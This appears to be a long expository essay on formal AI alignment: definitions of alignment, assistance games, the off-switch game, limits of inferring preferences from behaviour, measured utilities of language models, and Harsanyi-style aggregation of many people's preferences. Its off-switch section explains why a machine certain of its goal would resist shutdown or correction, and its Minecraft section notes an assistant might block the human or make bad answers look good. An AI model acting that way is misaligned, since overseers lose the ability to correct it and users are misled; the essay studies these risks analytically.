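The AI safety researcher Gordon Worley defines an AI as aligned with a person over a set of options if, for any two options x and y, it ranks x at least as high as y whenever she does. Worley decided against requiring the AI and the person to have identical utility functions, because people may not have consistent preferences and an AI may need preferences about things a person doesn't care about, such as details of its own code. Worley also rejected requiring the AI to give every option at least as much utility as she does, because the numbers in two different utility functions are not on a common scale.

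How strict the definition is depends on the options. In the earlier example of the reform, a machine with the neighbour's utility function would be aligned with the woman over sure futures, but it would refuse the reform she wants. If the options include all lotteries, and both rankings satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the definition is much stricter. The machine must then be indifferent wherever she is, so its utility function is a·u + b, where u is hers and a is not negative. If a is positive, the machine ranks every lottery exactly as she does. If a is zero, it is indifferent between all futures and still meets the definition, though it would be useless to her. To exclude this case, we can also require the machine to share her strict preferences.

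Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who does their best but sometimes misunderstands an instruction or overlooks a side effect.

The two definitions differ on a machine that buys apples because all its evidence suggests that the person likes them best, when she actually prefers oranges. By Christiano's definition, the machine is aligned but has made a mistake. By Worley's, it is not aligned, because it ranks apples above oranges and she does not. Suppose instead that an orange-seller has built a machine that always ranks oranges first. Its ranking of fruit matches hers, so it meets Worley's definition, but it doesn't meet Christiano's because it isn't trying to do what she wants.

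Christiano's definition separates the problem of getting a machine to help from the problem of giving it enough knowledge to help well, and he regards the first as more urgent. Wei Dai, another AI safety writer, objected that this excludes some equally urgent problems from "alignment", such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise, partly because the meaning of "what she wants" is unclear. The ranking of lotteries is one way to make that phrase precise.

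In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell condenses his proposal into three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Such a machine tries to help from the start, and its ranking should come closer to the person's as it learns.

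### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. Its two players, a human and a robot, act in the same world. A parameter θ stands for the human's preferences and determines the reward function. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. At each step, both players see the state of the world s and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the world moves to a new state. They try to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

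The robot learns by Bayes' rule. After it sees the human take action a, its probability for each θ becomes

P(θ given a) = P(a given θ) · P(θ) / P(a).

The term P(a given θ) models human behaviour by giving the probability that someone with preferences θ would do a. The robot then calculates the expected utility of each of its own actions under every θ, averages each action's results using its new probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average.

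Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes the person acts without regard to the robot. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell illustrated the difference with a robot that watches someone's morning routine. If the robot adopted her reward function as its own, it would wash its face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it makes coffee for her while she washes her face. She also knows it is watching, so she may change what she does to teach it. Neither player needs a separate instruction to teach or learn, because both gain when the robot understands her.

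*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the change in a robot's beliefs depends on the human's whole policy, meaning what she would do under each preference she might have, as well as on the action it sees. A robot that sees her point at a cup, for example, learns more if she would have pointed elsewhere had she wanted something else.

Solving such a game is hard because each player's best behaviour depends on the other's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game can be treated as a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its current probabilities for θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the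 human is rational.

The model includes two design choices that do not follow from the theory of lotteries. It adds up rewards from moment to moment, which leaves out preferences about patterns across time unless the state includes a record of the past. It also averages over candidate utility functions, which requires a common scale for them. Suppose a robot gives a 60% probability to a function on which tidying the desk is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, and 40% to a function with those values reversed. Tidying has the higher expected utility, 0.6 to 0.4, so the robot tidies the desk. Doubling every number in the second function does not change the preferences it describes, but leaving the desk alone now has the higher expected utility, 0.8 to 0.6. The person's ranking does not determine the scale, so the designer has to choose one.

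### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows how teaching arises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it, and Russell worked it out with numbers in *Provably Beneficial AI*. A woman wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. The robot starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

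She moves first and can make two items in any combination. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she were alone, she would make two staples, which are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her. One of each is worth 1.00, and two paperclips are worth 0.98.

But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is probably well below one half. Among people who would make two staples when working alone, the average θ is 0.25, and at that value 90 staples are worth 67.5, while 50 of each are worth only 50. The robot therefore makes 90 staples, which are worth only 45.90 to her because she only slightly prefers staples. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she cares about both almost equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

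| She makes | Worth to her | The robot makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 45.08 |

Her best move is to give up 0.02 at the start and make one of each. The same reasoning applies to anyone whose θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. When both players understand this, making one of each signals that the person values the two about equally.

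If the robot had ignored her and relied on its prior, it would still have made 50 of each, and her own two staples would have brought the total to 51.02. A robot that learns can therefore do worse for her than one that doesn't, if she behaves as though it weren't watching. Averaged across all possible values of θ, however, the total rises from 51.5 with a robot that ignores the human to 69 with one that learns from a human who acts as if alone. Teaching adds only about 0.3 to that average, because it makes a difference only for people who value the two items almost equally.

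### When a machine has reason to defer

A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal changes this. In the game, a robot considers an action that is worth U to a person, but the robot doesn't know U. It can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for her to approve it or switch the robot off.

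Suppose the robot gives an 80% probability to U being 10 and a 20% probability to U being −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot does better to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Her decision gives the robot information about what she wants, and information that can be obtained without a penalty, as it can here, never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility.

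This reason to wait weakens if she makes mistakes. Suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is less than one third. The more confident the robot is, the less error it should tolerate before acting at once. If it is 98% sure that the action is worth 10, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so acting at once is better even if her error rate is only 4%. If it is certain, acting at once is better if she has any chance of error. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on its own. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and the toddler has no idea when to press a red button, so the car should not offer one.

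The robot also has no reason to wait if it treats the human's decision as a random event. If she presses the switch with a fixed probability unrelated to U, waiting is only a mixture of acting and being off, which can't be better than both. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of limited human rationality, that a robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. Like *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), it allows for people who find some options incomparable.

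A machine that learns will therefore defer less over time. This is harmless if it has learned the right preferences, though it still has reason to listen when she knows a relevant fact that it doesn't. But if its prior gave her true utility function a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability, and the machine may become certain of the wrong one. It would then resist correction for the same reason as a machine with a fixed goal. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the usual models make a mistake of this kind from the start, since they include uncertainty about which utility function a person has but assume that she has one.

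Hadfield-Menell describes assistance games as mainly an analytical tool. As he was finishing his doctorate, he told AXRP that designing a current system as the solution to such a game would not by itself do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the available inference methods could not track uncertainty well enough in a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

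Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a plan that an AI assistant cannot see. The player and the assistant can both place and break blocks. The pair gains a point for each correct move and loses a point for each incorrect one.

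A standard reinforcement learning method called PPO failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's moves were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version, which was rewarded only for its own moves, built just 7% of the house. The researchers warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could make the moves itself.

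The AssistanceZero method separates learning the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

The simulated human supplies the theory's P(a given θ), and the choice of simulation made a large difference. Simulated players that maximised their reward built much faster than real players and predicted their actions poorly. Imitating recordings of five people over 18 sessions, combined with some planning, gave better results.

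They also trained assistants in ways that resemble the training of language models. An assistant that learned to predict human moves and then to imitate an expert helper built 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero. Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. The participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced ones.

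The experiment shows that a machine can infer a goal from a vast number of possibilities and give real people useful help before it is certain what the goal is. It did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots to give answers people prefer, because the researchers found it hard to apply to the game. The goal was also unusually clear because the players had a plan of the finished house in front of them, and nobody has such a plan for the best complete future.

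Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models by treating each message in a conversation as a move. A simulated user would have a task that the assistant couldn't see, and a separate model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions. If the judge were harder to fool than the user, the assistant would also gain less by making a bad answer look good to the user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies the problem theoretically, using a repeated game in which the preference can differ from round to round and the assistant sees only the human's actions.

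### Why behaviour does not settle what she prefers

All these methods need a model of how people act on their preferences. Russell gives the example of someone who loses at chess because of a bad move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. The machine needs to know how people make mistakes, and ideally it would learn this from their behaviour, along with their preferences.

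*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that a machine can't infer an irrational person's preferences from her behavior alone. The paper represents a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. The machine sees the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For example, one planner produces π whatever the reward function is. The result holds even if the machine already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so more observation would not help. This problem did not arise for rankings of whole histories because there we assumed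 that the person chose what she preferred.

Such a planner looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They found that several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing at all, and this is just how she behaves.
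- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and she always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does at every moment, and she always fails.

Informally, a sensible explanation will probably be longer, because it has to describe her particular biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a sensible explanation also has a negated version, (−p, −R), in which her wants are reversed and she plans so badly that she gets the opposite of what she wants. This version makes the same predictions and needs only a few more symbols, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

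The paper illustrates this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards, and she calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have judged from the odds that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but here they lead to the same action.

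We could usually find out which is true by watching Alice on other occasions or by asking her, but both depend on assumptions about people. Her answer is also behaviour, and it is evidence of her preferences only if we assume that she usually tells the truth and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a mistake. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions.

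AI researchers most often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of someone choosing an action is proportional to exp(U/β), where U is the action's utility to her and β measures how often she errs. This rules out the possibility that she wants the opposite of what she usually chooses, because she must choose better actions more often than worse ones. The assumption works badly when mistakes are systematic, because the machine will treat a mistake that someone makes every day as a preference. Other researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the present.

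A machine's assumptions about a person's rationality also determine whether it can recognise manipulation. Suppose an advertisement pressures a man into buying a watch. Two explanations fit his behaviour. If the machine assumes that he is equally rational before and after seeing the advertisement, it will conclude that he wanted the watch. If it assumes that the pressure impaired his judgement, it can conclude that his preferences are unchanged and that the advertisement led him to act against them.

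### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong later proposed his own normative assumptions, which he explains in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). People can be wrong about what they want, and they can lie about it. When they lie, they usually know that they are saying one thing and thinking another. Armstrong therefore locates a person's preferences in her mental models of the world, where she labels some outcomes good and others bad.

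These models include very little of the world. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema thinks about the film, herself and the friend, and little else. Armstrong calls the resulting judgement a partial preference. It covers a few situations and falls far short of a ranking of complete futures.

The machine would have to identify a person's partial preferences and then combine them into a single utility function. Armstrong gives default rules for combining them. The rules add together preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow, since few of them are exact opposites. Preferences about the kind of person she is, such as wanting to believe only what is true, are more fragile, so the rules combine them to avoid losing too much of any one. She may also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as wishing that money mattered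 less in her friendships. Strong meta-preferences can override the defaults, but the process must always produce an answer.

Armstrong says he wants a utility function mainly because it is stable. He expects people's preferences to move towards one anyway, because of the pressure to be consistent, and he would rather set it now than let it drift in a direction nobody controls. He rejects the more familiar idea of letting people revise their views until those views are consistent. Very simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent, so that process could discard much of what people care about.

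Armstrong thinks the greatest difficulty is that people have no preferences about many situations. If an elected leader starts to behave like an autocrat, citizens may be unsure whether to resist him as a tyrant or vote him out as they would a bad government. Their existing preferences about tyrants and governments don't settle which to do. Armstrong accepts great changes to the world but advises against futures in which our moral categories no longer apply. The distant futures in Russell's definition include many of that kind, and the default rules would supply much of their ranking.

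The proposal's assumptions are explicit, which is an advantage given the result about planners and rewards. But its first stage requires a machine to recognise a preference inside a human brain, and Armstrong regards this stage as the most important because it defines what human preferences are. Adding partial preferences together also raises the problem of scale again. If a person's wish for company and her wish to save money come from separate mental models, something has to determine how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

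### Measuring the rankings of language models

It is much easier to ask a language model thousands of questions than to ask a person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers of 23 models fit a utility function. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

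The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 1, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. The sizes of the gaps between outcomes therefore come from how consistently a model chooses, while in the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction they come from choices between lotteries.

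This makes the test with lotteries informative, because the two ways of measuring gaps could have disagreed. The researchers offered the models gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, fitted a utility to each gamble from the models' choices, and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. The difference was smaller in larger models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a circle.

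These results show that large language models' answers fit expected utility better than small models' answers do, but not that they fit it fully. The question format also guarantees some of the order in the answers, because a model that had to answer "A" or "B" couldn't reply that the outcomes were incomparable. The researchers measured completeness by how decisively and consistently the model chose. These answers only partly predicted the models' decisions on open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. On those questions, the largest models named the option with their highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

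A ranking can be coherent without being good. The researchers estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. If someone asks the model directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, it may answer no.

They then tried to replace one model's ranking with a better one. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having language models answer as people with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to give the assembly's answers. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. This is close to a test of alignment in Worley's sense, because it compares two rankings pair by pair. But the assembly contained no people, so the model learned to match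 language models' imitations of citizens. The trained ranking was also a poor guide to what the model would choose when it could answer freely. On open-ended questions, it picked the option with its own highest utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards.

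## Combining many people's rankings by adding utilities

Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly that had many members but gave one answer to each question, so they needed a rule for combining the members' answers. Any machine whose actions affect more than one person needs such a rule. In economics, an aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's rankings into one. Economists imagine a planner who applies the rule, and here that planner is the machine.

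In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that, under a few assumptions, a planner has to multiply each person's utility by a fixed weight and add up the results. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researchers who want AI to follow humanity's combined preferences usually appeal to this theorem.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, starts from three axioms, given here in a slightly fuller modern form:

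- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The planner's ranking satisfies them too.
- The Pareto principle holds. If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as q, so does the planner, and if someone also strictly prefers p, the planner strictly prefers it.

The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the futures, and it fails if they don't. Given all this, the planner ranks lotteries by the expected value of

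W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + constant,

where u₁ to uₙ are the people's utility functions and every weight w can be a positive number. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) restates the theorem for machine learning and stresses that the weights cannot change with the circumstances. A planner who gives Ann twice Ben's weight when the question is housing must do the same when it is medicine.

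Addition comes from requiring the planner, like everyone else, to rank lotteries consistently. None of the axioms includes addition, and the Pareto principle alone would also allow a planner to multiply people's utilities, for example, as long as they are all positive.

The population also has to be the same in every future. Harsanyi notes that adding and averaging utilities give the same ranking when the number of people is fixed, but not when it varies. He prefers the average when it varies. Complete futures differ greatly in population. A future with ten billion fairly contented people may have a higher total and a lower average than one with five billion very happy people, and the theorem does not determine which is better.

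### Why the planner has to add

Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about three futures for their country. In future A, farms cover nearly all the land. In future B, farms and forest share it, and in future C, most of it returns to forest. Ann likes A best and C least, and she finds B as good as a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of C. Ben likes C best and A least, and he finds B as good as a 60% chance of C with a 40% chance of A. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ann's utilities for A, B and C are therefore 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.6 and 1.

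We can draw each future as a point on a graph, with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. A is at (1, 0), B at (0.6, 0.6) and C at (0, 1). A lottery is also a point, because it has an expected utility for each person. An even chance of A and C is at (0.5, 0.5), halfway along the line from A to C. The lotteries over all three futures fill the triangle with corners A, B and C.

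If two lotteries lie at the same point, Ann and Ben are both indifferent between them, so by the Pareto principle the planner is too. Suppose a fourth future, D, lies at (0.4, 0.4). An even chance of B and D is then at (0.5, 0.5), the same point as an even chance of A and C. The planner must be indifferent between these two lotteries, so W(B) + W(D) = W(A) + W(C). The planner's utilities for A, B and C therefore determine the utility for D.

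The planner's utility for a mixture of two lotteries is the average of its utilities for them, weighted by their probabilities. The planner's utility therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line across the triangle. If we draw this utility as a height above the graph, we get a flat, tilted surface, whose height is a number times Ann's utility, plus a number times Ben's, plus a constant. The Pareto principle makes both numbers positive, because the surface has to rise when one person gains and the other loses nothing. With more people the graph has more dimensions, but the argument is the same.

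Harsanyi's published proof contained a mistake, as Peitler and Schlag note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024), but other economists have since given many correct proofs. Real planners may satisfy the assumptions only roughly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the Pareto principle nearly holds, the planner's utility is still close to a weighted sum.

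### What the weights do

The choice among A, B and C depends on how much each person's utility counts.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Sum with weights of 3 to 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 |

With equal weights, the planner chooses the compromise, B. It still chooses B as long as Ann's weight is between two-thirds and one and a half times Ben's. If Ann counts three times as much as Ben, it chooses A.

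However, because the unit of utility is arbitrary, the numbers 3, 1.8 and 0 describe Ann's preferences just as well. If a programmer adds these numbers to Ben's without weights, the totals are 3, 2.4 and 1, and the machine chooses A, even though neither person's preferences have changed. Adding 10 to all of Ann's utilities would not change the choice, because it would raise every total equally. Harsanyi (2008) says in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that a sum requires people's utilities to have the same unit but not the same zero point.

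The axioms do not determine which weights to use. Any positive weights produce a planner that satisfies all of them, since each axiom concerns either one ranking at a time or cases where nobody disagrees. Ann's choices between lotteries show that moving from C to B is worth more to her than moving from B to A, but not whether it is worth more than Ben's loss. Greaves concludes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi's argument supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, only in a weighted form.

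Harsanyi obtained equal weights from a fourth axiom, which requires the planner to treat individuals alike. *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) makes this precise by requiring the planner to be indifferent when people exchange utility levels, so that 5 for Ann and 2 for Ben is as good as 2 for Ann and 5 for Ben. This condition is reasonable only if 5 means the same for both of them, so someone has to make that interpersonal comparison before applying it.

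Harsanyi thought people could compare different people's utilities by empathy. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert tries to work out which friend would enjoy it most by imagining having each friend's tastes, upbringing and circumstances. He represented this with a function V(position, characteristics), which gives the utility that a person with given psychological characteristics would get from a given position in life. Differences between people's utilities then come only from their positions and characteristics, because the psychological laws behind V are the same for everyone.

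Harsanyi also proposed a way to use such comparisons, in which a person chooses between societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them. If Ann's and Ben's utilities are on a common scale, the expected utility of an equal chance of being either is 0.5 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.5 in C, so an impartial person would choose B. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but argued that people should choose the society whose worst-off member does best. Harsanyi considered this an irrational way to handle risk.

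Harsanyi admitted that no observation can directly test the assumption that similar people have similar feelings. He argued that we rely on the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all, and that refusing to compare people would leave us unable to decide which hungry relative should get the last nut. He was less confident about unfamiliar pleasures. If a group claims to get intense enjoyment from an obscure kind of abstract art, an outsider may have no way to tell whether they really do.

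A machine could use far more evidence about people than someone deciding who gets a ticket could. But the evidence would not determine the scale of each person's utilities, just as behaviour alone did not determine one person's preferences. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) studies how an AI could serve many people whose reward functions it knows. It therefore argues strongly for rules that give the same result however we rescale each person's reward function.

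### Giving everyone the same range

One simple rule sets each person's utility to 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, then adds everyone's utilities together. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposed something similar for a powerful AI. The AI would ask people to assign possible futures values between 0 and 1, then average their answers. The book likens this limit on each person's values to the principle of "one person, one vote".

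Peitler and Schlag give this rule a more formal defence. They distinguish the menu, which contains the options that are available now, from the setting, which contains every option that could conceivably arise. They then consider five conditions:

- Rationality: the planner's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Strong Pareto: this is the Pareto principle as stated above.
- Anonymity: the planner's ranking stays the same if people exchange preferences.
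- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: only preferences among options on the menu count.
- Menu independence: removing an option from the menu does not change how the planner ranks the others.

No aggregation rule satisfies all five. The result is related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, and the example of Ann and Ben shows why it holds. Suppose that only A and B are available. Ann prefers A and Ben prefers B, and independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents the planner from considering how either option compares with C. Their preferences are then symmetric, and Peitler and Schlag prove that the planner must be indifferent in such cases. By the same reasoning, the planner must be indifferent between B and C when only those two are available. Menu independence requires the planner to remain indifferent among A, B and C when all three are available, and rationality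 then requires it to be indifferent between B and an even chance of A and C. But Ann and Ben both prefer B to that gamble, since it gives each of them 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the planner violates the Pareto principle.

Peitler and Schlag keep rationality, the Pareto principle and anonymity, and weaken one of the other two conditions. They call an option comparable to a set of others if, for each person, some lottery over the others is exactly as good. This means that the option is not better than all the others, or worse than all of them, for anyone. For example, B is comparable to A and C, but C is not comparable to A and B, because it is worse than both for Ann.

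Suppose that removing options must leave the planner's ranking unchanged only when those options are comparable to the ones that remain. Then, if the setting contains enough options, exactly one rule satisfies the conditions. It scales each person's utilities so that their best option on the menu gets 1 and their worst gets 0, then adds them across people. With A, B and C on the menu, B wins by 1.2 to 1. If C becomes impossible, B becomes Ann's worst option and Ben's best, so A and B tie at 1.

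Alternatively, the planner can keep menu independence and consider preferences about options outside the menu, but only when those options are not comparable to the rest of the setting. This also leaves exactly one rule, which gives each person's best option in the whole setting a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. Under this rule, C still counts when it is unavailable, and B still beats A.

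In *Individual and Social Welfare*, the economist Pearce (2021) gives an example of why options outside the menu might matter. Someone must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. The chooser then learns that the four would each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that will be treated only under y. Nobody's order of preference has changed, yet almost anyone would now choose y.

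Peitler and Schlag add four imaginary options, in each of which one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. Suppose that on a scale from death to the best option, the extra toy is worth 0.001 to each of these four. Their utilities for x and y are then 1 and 0.999. The fifth child's are 0 and, say, 0.999. The totals are 4 for x and 4.995 for y, so the rule based on the whole setting selects y, and the fifth child lives. With only two options on the menu, the rule based on the menu gives 1 to the option each child prefers and 0 to the other, whether the child prefers it for one more toy or to stay alive, so x wins by 4 to 1.

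Normalisation also gives different results from adding up money. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a company sells to equal numbers of students and adults. It charges students $20 and adults $35 if it may set separate prices, and $30 if it must charge everyone the same. The usual economic measure, consumer surplus, is the amount customers would have been willing to pay beyond the price. Moving to a single price lowers it from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and raises it from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults, so the total rises. Peitler and Schlag instead measure each group's surplus on a scale from 0, for buying nothing, to 1, for paying only the production cost, which is zero here. The students' utility falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the adults' rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. The total falls, so separate prices are better. If students made up less than about 29% of the customers,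 the single price would be better.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining and the setting-based rule for public policy. The setting-based rule seems more suitable for a machine that ranks complete futures, but the setting then contains every conceivable future. Suppose we add a future E in which Ann is tortured for years. She finds E so terrible that C, her worst option so far, is as good to her as an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of E. On a scale from 0 for E to 1 for A, her utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.92 and 0.8. Ben finds E as good as B, so his utilities stay the same. The totals are now 1 for A, 1.52 for B and 1.8 for C, so the planner chooses C, Ann's least favorite of the three realistic options.

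Ann has lost influence over how her country uses its land because she greatly fears something unrelated. If Ben feared some future just as much, the balance between them would return. The rule therefore gives less say in ordinary matters to people whose best and worst imaginable futures are very far apart. It can't be used for someone whose utility has no upper bound, since there is no best future to set to 1. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could adjust the context for each case could justify almost any choice.

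### Does the sum measure well-being?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi's theorem does not support utilitarianism, because utilities derived from choices between lotteries may not measure how well off people are. Suppose that B puts Ann and Ben's well-being each only 36% of the way from their worst option to their best, but because they dislike risk, they find B as good as a 60% chance of their best option and a 40% chance of their worst. If we add their well-being, B scores 0.72 while A and C each score 1, so either extreme beats the compromise that adding utilities favours.

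Harsanyi replied that utilities reflect more than a taste for gambling. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, the prize must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a car. Someone who risks his life escaping from a country that denies him a university education shows how much he values that education, and Harsanyi thought a planner should give his desire for it great weight. The argument is persuasive when people take risks because of what is at stake, but less so for two people who differ only in how much they enjoy gambling.

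Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She tentatively suggests that before the 1940s, the meaning of "well-being" was too imprecise to settle whether one improvement was twice as large as another. She compares this with asking whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, which could refer to side length, face area or volume. Harsanyi gave "well-being" a more exact meaning and then proved something about it. On this view, Sen's question has no definite answer. Sen, however, believed that we can know amounts of well-being through introspection, independently of choices between lotteries.

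A machine that serves preferences can avoid part of this dispute. In the example, a planner who adds well-being also prefers a coin toss between A and C to B, by 1 to 0.72. But Ann and Ben both prefer B to the coin toss, so this planner would overrule a unanimous preference, which a planner who adds utilities never does. But the dispute comes up again when we choose the weights, because the usual reason for giving two people equal weight is that a unit of utility does them equal good.

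### The fair coin

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to the assumption that the planner's ranking satisfies the independence axiom. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Ann and Ben need it equally. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, but many people think tossing a coin would be better, since it would give each of them a fair chance.

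A planner with this view violates independence. Giving Ann the dose for certain is the same as a coin toss in which she gets it on both heads and tails. A fair toss differs only on tails, when Ben gets the dose instead. If the fair toss is better, then by independence giving the dose to Ben is better than giving it to Ann. But by the same argument with the names exchanged, giving it to Ann is better than giving it to Ben. Peitler and Schlag use this argument against two well-known methods of bargaining. One of them, John Nash's, maximises the product of people's gains. The fair toss gives each person an expected gain of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, while giving the dose to either person for certain gives a product of 0.

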